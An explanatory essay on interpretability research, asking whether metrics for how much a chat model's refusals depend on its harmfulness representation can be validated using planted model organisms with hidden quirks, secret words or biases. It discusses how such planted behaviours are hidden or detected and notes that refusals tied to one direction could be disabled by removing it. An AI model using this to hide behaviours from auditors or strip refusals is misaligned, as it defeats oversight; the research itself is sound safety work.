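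The method combines a path in the weights with a test on actual inputs, so a connected unit that never fires should get an importance of 0. But it has trouble separating circuits whose matrices add up to a rank-one matrix. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a toy network with 64 known circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide, where the circuits form eight groups of this kind. The penalty on importance doesn't favour separating the circuits within a group, so the method could report eight components instead of 64. Each component would count as important whenever any circuit in its group was. If harmfulness and alarming words fed two circuits in the same group, the decomposition couldn't show which of the two refusal depended on.

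Researchers have since applied the approach to a small language model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a version that searches for the most damaging combinations of pieces to remove has split about 28 million of the model's weights into 38,912 rank-one pieces. There is no list of the model's true circuits to compare these pieces with, so merged circuits would be much harder to notice than in the toy network.

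## Do results on planted models carry over to ordinary models?

A metric that measures a planted dependence correctly may still mismeasure one in an ordinary model. Ordinary training may produce a kind of dependence that no builder has planted. The metric may also respond to side effects of the planting, which an ordinary model doesn't have. And the builder's label may be only one of several correct descriptions of the model, so a score can differ from the label without being wrong.

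Most of the evidence on the first two problems comes from a related task, in which researchers give a model a hidden quirk and check whether an interpretability tool can reveal it. A coupling metric instead measures how strongly a known behaviour depends on a known representation. A tool could fail to reveal a quirk and still measure a specified dependence well, or the reverse, so these studies bear on coupling metrics only by analogy. They do show how much a planted model's internals vary with the method used to plant the behaviour.

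### Traces of fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms built on seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught some of them false facts, and others to give bad medical advice or to play a game with a secret word. For each organism, they ran the fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

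This average difference contained a lot of information about the fine-tuning. When they converted it into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. When they added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing a baking manual. An AI agent given these results and allowed five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

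Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, because all the training texts shared a topic and a constant push towards that topic would lower the training loss. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and replaced the part of each model's state that lay along the average difference with its value in the original model. The models then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary web text better. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

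A constant push affects some coupling metrics more than others. Suppose the refusal score is 3 times the value along the harmfulness direction, which is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. Fine-tuning then adds 2 to both values. Swapping the values between a harmless and a harmful request still changes each score by 3, because the added 2 cancels. Setting the value to zero lowers the scores by 6 and 9, compared with 0 and 3 before fine-tuning. The average drop rises from 1.5 to 7.5, although the score depends on harmfulness as much as before. If later layers respond nonlinearly, the push could distort the swap result as well.

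Traces also make the choice of negatives important. If the models with a planted dependence were fine-tuned and those without one were the original models, a metric that only detected fine-tuning would get an AUROC of 1.0. The negatives therefore need the same kind of training on the same prompts, as the harmfulness twin and the word twin have. A metric then can't tell the twins apart by the traces of topic they share, but it could still use any trace that comes from learning one rule instead of the other.

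The same study offers a better control for erasure than a random direction. Erasing a random direction may have almost no effect on later layers, so a larger effect from erasing the direction being tested is only weak evidence that the model depends on it. Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between the original model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens, which probably lies among the directions the model uses. Replacing activations along these control directions changed the loss very little in two of the three models. In the third, a version of Gemma 3, doing so had a noticeable effect, probably because fine-tuning had changed its activations more generally.

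### The same behaviour from different training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They trained 61 models to show one of three harmless quirks: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They started from two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo2 and Gemma 3, and used four kinds of training:

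- Transcript training fine-tunes the model on conversations that show the quirk.
- Document training uses articles, advertisements and other texts with the quirk woven in.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a response with the quirk over one without it.
- Integrated DPO alters part of the preference data from OLMo's own post-training and reruns that stage, so the model learns the quirk along with everything else.

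They ran each of the first three once on the quirk data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data, for seven methods in all. Integrated DPO is the closest to how a behaviour would arise in ordinary training.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Nearly all came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's rate on held-out prompts. For example, the OLMo models with the food quirk showed it in 9 to 15 per cent of answers about food, up from 3 per cent before training.

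They also made 96 distilled models. Each was a fresh copy of one base model, trained on transcripts generated by a version of the other base model that had been either trained or merely instructed to show the quirk.

The main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows the average share of attempts in which an AI investigator identified the quirk from the oracle's answers on unrelated prompts.

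| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All 61 directly trained models, less a few whose outputs gave the quirk away | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from any trained model | 16.3% |
| Distilled from transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Distilled from document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Distilled from ordinary DPO models | 6.0% |
| Distilled from integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

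Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest score for almost every quirk on both base models, both with the oracles and with steering. Distillation lowered the oracle scores by 5 to 55 percentage points. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods varied with the quirk, tool and base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference, though this was checked only for the cake quirk. Generating new training data for the submarine quirk made the quirk harder to find, even at the same strength.

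Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons of OLMo models, it lowered oracle accuracy in two, raised it in two and hardly changed it in four. Minder and colleagues had found a much clearer benefit in their models. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning texts was enough to reduce the traces substantially, although the smallest Llama model then learned its false facts less well.

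Integrated training may have scored low partly because the oracles read the difference between a model and its ancestor. An integrated model's ancestor presumably predates the whole preference stage, so the difference would include much that is unrelated to the quirk. When the oracles read the food models' activations without subtracting the ancestor's, all versions scored about the same.

A low score also doesn't make a model realistic. Distilled models are hard to read, but nobody has shown that they are hard to read for the same reasons as ordinary models. Szablewski and colleagues used small models and harmless quirks, and matched the models only on how often they showed the quirk.

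The analogy suggests testing a coupling metric by planting the same dependence in several ways, at matched refusal rates, and checking whether the metric still ranks the models correctly. This is difficult with integrated training, which controls only what the model does and so provides no label for which representation the behaviour depends on. A builder could add the swaps used to train the twins, but this would make the training less like ordinary training.

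### Staying close to the original model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, judge realism by the finished model instead of its training. A good organism should show the target behaviour when its trigger is present and stop when the trigger is removed. It should keep the original model's general knowledge and chat quality. Its written reasoning should be hard to tell from the original's, and the average activation difference should not reveal the target behaviour.

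By these criteria, the Pando models had drifted from their original, Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues took the rules from 80 of the car-buying models trained without explanations and used DPO to train each rule into the original model, again requiring at least 95 per cent accuracy. The chat score is out of 10, and the ranges cover averages for rules of different depths.

| | Original Gemma | Released Pando models | Retrained models |
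|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 7.5 | 5.9–6.7 | 6.9–7.1 |
| Judge's accuracy in telling the reasoning from Gemma's (50% is guessing) | 50% | 76–78% | 53–58% |

They then repeated the Pando prediction task with nine methods. The logit lens, which converts internal states directly into words, tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and chat quality. Changes in the four measures of capability and naturalness explained 25 per cent of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. For the plain gradient, which is closer to a coupling metric, these changes explained 1 per cent. For relevance patching they explained 14 per cent, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for testing nine methods. The results therefore give no sign that the gradient's performance depends on these aspects of realism, though the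 task measures prediction and not coupling.

The readout improved in one retrained model, whose rule depended mostly on a car's brand and usually gave BMWs a "no". After retraining, the word "BMW" moved towards the top of the readout on prompts where a BMW got a "no" and disappeared from it where a BMW got a "yes". In four runs out of five, the AI agent then recovered a rule that mentioned the brand, compared with one in five before retraining.

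Wang and colleagues also found that differences between planted rules can distort comparisons between planted models. Among the released Pando models, almost every method did better on the more capable ones, and so did an agent that saw only ten examples of inputs and answers, without access to the model's internals or its chat. This happened because some decision trees have branches that lead to the same answer, so they amount to a simpler rule. A simpler rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage to the model's capabilities. Once Wang and colleagues controlled for this, the link between capability and performance disappeared.

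In 10 of the 20 trees with a nominal depth of two, a single field was enough to reproduce every answer in the sample. If a builder labels every field in the tree as used, a metric that correctly gives 0 to a field with no effect will look wrong. Labels should therefore be based on how changing a field affects the answer.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to find, while Wang and colleagues found that models closer to their originals are easier to read with the logit lens. The second study reanalysed 19 of the OLMo models from the first, so the two findings can be compared directly.

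The link with capability appeared when the logit lens was applied to a model's own activations, where the rank correlation with general knowledge was 0.76. The correlation was 0.16 when the lens was applied to the difference between the model and its ancestor. For the oracles, it was −0.08 with differences and −0.31 without. None of these last three correlations was clearly different from zero. The low scores for integrated training came mainly from oracles and steering applied to differences, so the two findings concern different measurements.

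Most of the 0.76 also reflects a split between training methods. Models trained with DPO, including the integrated models, generally had more knowledge, better chat quality and higher logit-lens scores than those trained on transcripts or documents. Among the five submarine models, the integrated one had the highest logit-lens score, with a probability of 0.00087 on relevant words, compared with about 0.0007 for the two other DPO models and 0.00016 for the two transcript-trained ones. A model that is among the hardest to read with an oracle can therefore still be the easiest to read with the logit lens.

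These probabilities are tiny, and a few words, such as "ships", turned up in all five models, so the score may partly reflect something other than the quirk. The sample is also small. Staying closer to the original model had no consistent effect on readability in a new set of models that Wang and colleagues trained to make biased medical decisions. Models with a racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more medical knowledge, whereas those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept better chat quality.

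The two groups also give different advice from Minder and colleagues on mixing in other data. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because it made the medical models' reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons, apparently by changing its style. They prefer to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back:

W = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

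In one model with an age bias, merging with q = 0.8 left the biased answers as frequent as before but brought the model closer to the original in other respects. On a coupling testbed, such merging would change the label, which is the strength of the planted dependence. If training had added one weight that reads harmfulness and another that passes the result on to refusal, multiplying each by 0.8 would leave 0.64 of the planted strength. The refusal rate might hardly change despite this loss, so the builder would have to measure the dependence again.

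### More than one correct description

Even if a planted dependence were perfectly natural, its label might not be the only explanation that fits the model. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

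Many different circuits in this network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. A search that started from two algorithms for XOR found several groups of neurons that matched each algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

XOR illustrates why this matters for coupling. It can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "only the first input, or only the second". Only the first algorithm has an intermediate variable for "both inputs are true". If a network matched both algorithms perfectly, swapping states could not show whether its answer depends on that variable.

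XOR has only four possible inputs, so they rule out few explanations. An explanation of a language model has to match the model on far more inputs, which rules out many candidates. But a language model also has far more parts in which to find a match, so the result on small networks doesn't show how serious the problem is in large models.

The word twin has the same ambiguity. Its refusal score is 4W − 2, where W is 1 if the request contains an alarming word, so the label for harmfulness H is 0. That label assumes that W stays fixed when H changes. Someone could instead describe the state by H and the difference D = H − W. The score is then 4(H − D) − 2, and raising H by 1 while D stays fixed raises the score by 4. Both the 0 and the 4 are correct for the same model, and this time the change of variables is linear.

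The label of 0 is still the useful one, because a person can reword a request to change H without changing W. But the builder has to say what stays fixed, and a metric that doesn't match the label may be measuring a different quantity. The builder should also check whether the planted variable is present in other layers before marking a metric wrong for detecting it there.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could accept more than one explanation as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone control it. They could also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

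Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that researchers state the assumptions under which their explanation is correct, as economists do when they make causal claims. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy behind it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the patch activates no dormant pathway, that the tested components cover every route to the output, and that the output measure captures the behaviour.

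Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in ten prominent interpretability papers. Where an assumption was needed, eight of the ten relied at least partly on a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the output. A check of 30 papers is weaker evidence, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about what counts as stating an assumption. Lin and Liu argue mainly from logic, which doesn't depend on these counts.

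Planted models can be used to test these assumptions one at a time. For example, a researcher can add a dormant pathway, as Liu and Chen did, and measure how often an intervention works through it. Applying the result to an ordinary model requires a further assumption, that the two models are alike in this respect, which should be listed with the others.

### How much weight can a planted test bear?

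The best argument for planted tests is that they can disqualify a metric. The twins are an easy case because the rule and direction are known and the prompts separate harmfulness from alarming words. If a metric gives both twins the same score, it can't be relied on to distinguish a used representation from an unused one. This failure also matters for ordinary models, which are more complicated and can contain the same source of confusion along with others.

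A failure on an easy test is also more informative than a pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all proposed metrics are good, and that 95 per cent of good metrics and 60 per cent of bad ones pass an easy test. A pass raises the chance that a metric is good from 50 to 61 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 11 per cent. The reason for the failure still matters, because a gradient that misses a dependence when the twin's refusal score is flat might work on a model whose score rises gradually.

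The best argument against relying on planted tests is that a metric could pass them and still fail on an ordinary model. In the InterpBench model for the name task, swapping a circuit node changes the answer far more often than in GPT-2 small, so a metric that misses small effects could pass on the InterpBench model and find nothing in GPT-2 small. Repeated use of one testbed makes this worse, because people adjust their metrics until they pass, and the adjustments may suit only that testbed. The Lottery adds that a researcher can choose among several reasonable training methods and get quite different results, so an honest but lucky choice could make a poor metric look good.

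A developer who wants to know whether refusals survive rewording can reword the requests and see. There is less need for a coupling metric when the changes that matter can be tested directly. Coupling metrics would be most useful for changes that nobody can try in advance, such as a new kind of jailbreak, but researchers need evidence that the score predicts their effects.

### From a low score to a claim of fragility

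Suppose a metric gives a low score for how far an ordinary chat model's refusals depend on its encoding of harmfulness. It is tempting to call the refusals fragile, meaning that they would give way under rewording, a jailbreak or a little more fine-tuning. But quite different models could produce the same low score:

| What may be true of the model | Are its refusals fragile? | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
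| Refusals follow surface cues such as alarming words | Yes, when the cues are missing | Harmful requests without the cues |
| Harmfulness is spread over many directions, and the metric changed only one | The score gives no reason to think so | Patch a larger subspace, then the whole state |
| A second copy takes over when the first is gone | Possibly less than usual | Insert the encoding as well as deleting it, and delete both copies |
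| The refusal score is flat at ordinary values | The score gives no reason to think so | Use full-size patches instead of gradients |
| Refusals rely on some other good signal, such as a representation of intent | Depends on that signal | Compare requests that differ only in that signal |

Lin and Liu make the same point as the second row, but about ablation in general: finding no effect may mean that the representation is distributed rather than absent.

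A high score wouldn't show that refusals are robust either. If every refusal depended on one direction, anyone able to edit the model could stop them all by removing that direction. Refusals would be harder to disable in a model with two independent routes to refusal, yet deleting either route alone would give a low score.

Before trusting the low score, the researcher should show that the metric could have found a dependence in this model. One way is to add a small known dependence of strength c on the same direction to a copy of the model, as described in the section on building planted models. Suppose the metric gives 0.2 on the original model, and the researcher adds a dependence of 0.5. If the metric then gives about 0.7, the low score is credible. If it gives 0.25, the metric is too insensitive in this model for a low score to mean much. This check covers only a clean, single-direction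 dependence, so it doesn't rule out the case in the second row of the table.

The score also needs to be compared with other effects. On pairs of requests that differ only in harmfulness, copying the whole state might change the refusal score by 4, while changing the harmfulness direction changes it by only 0.3. Most of the effect would then come through something other than that direction, and the researcher should find out what before drawing conclusions about the refusals. If copying the whole state also does little, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token. The effect of 0.3 should also be compared with the effects of directions taken from natural differences in activations, like those of Minder and colleagues. The cut-off for a "low" score should remain valid across planted models trained in several ways.

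Calling refusals fragile requires behavioural evidence and a statement of which change would stop them. In the twin series, the models that depend less on harmfulness refuse fewer of the harmful requests that lack an alarming word, but all the models refuse equally often when the word is present. Even in that series, low dependence makes refusals fragile only to the removal of the word.

To test whether a low coupling score predicts fragile refusals in ordinary models, a researcher could take several models that refuse standard requests equally often, measure the coupling in each, and then reword the requests or fine-tune the models a little further. If the models with lower scores lost more of their refusals, and the same held for models not used to set the cut-off, a low score would be evidence of fragility against those changes. None of the studies discussed here has run that test. Without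 it, a low coupling score shows only how much the refusal score moved when someone changed one direction at one layer on a particular set of requests.
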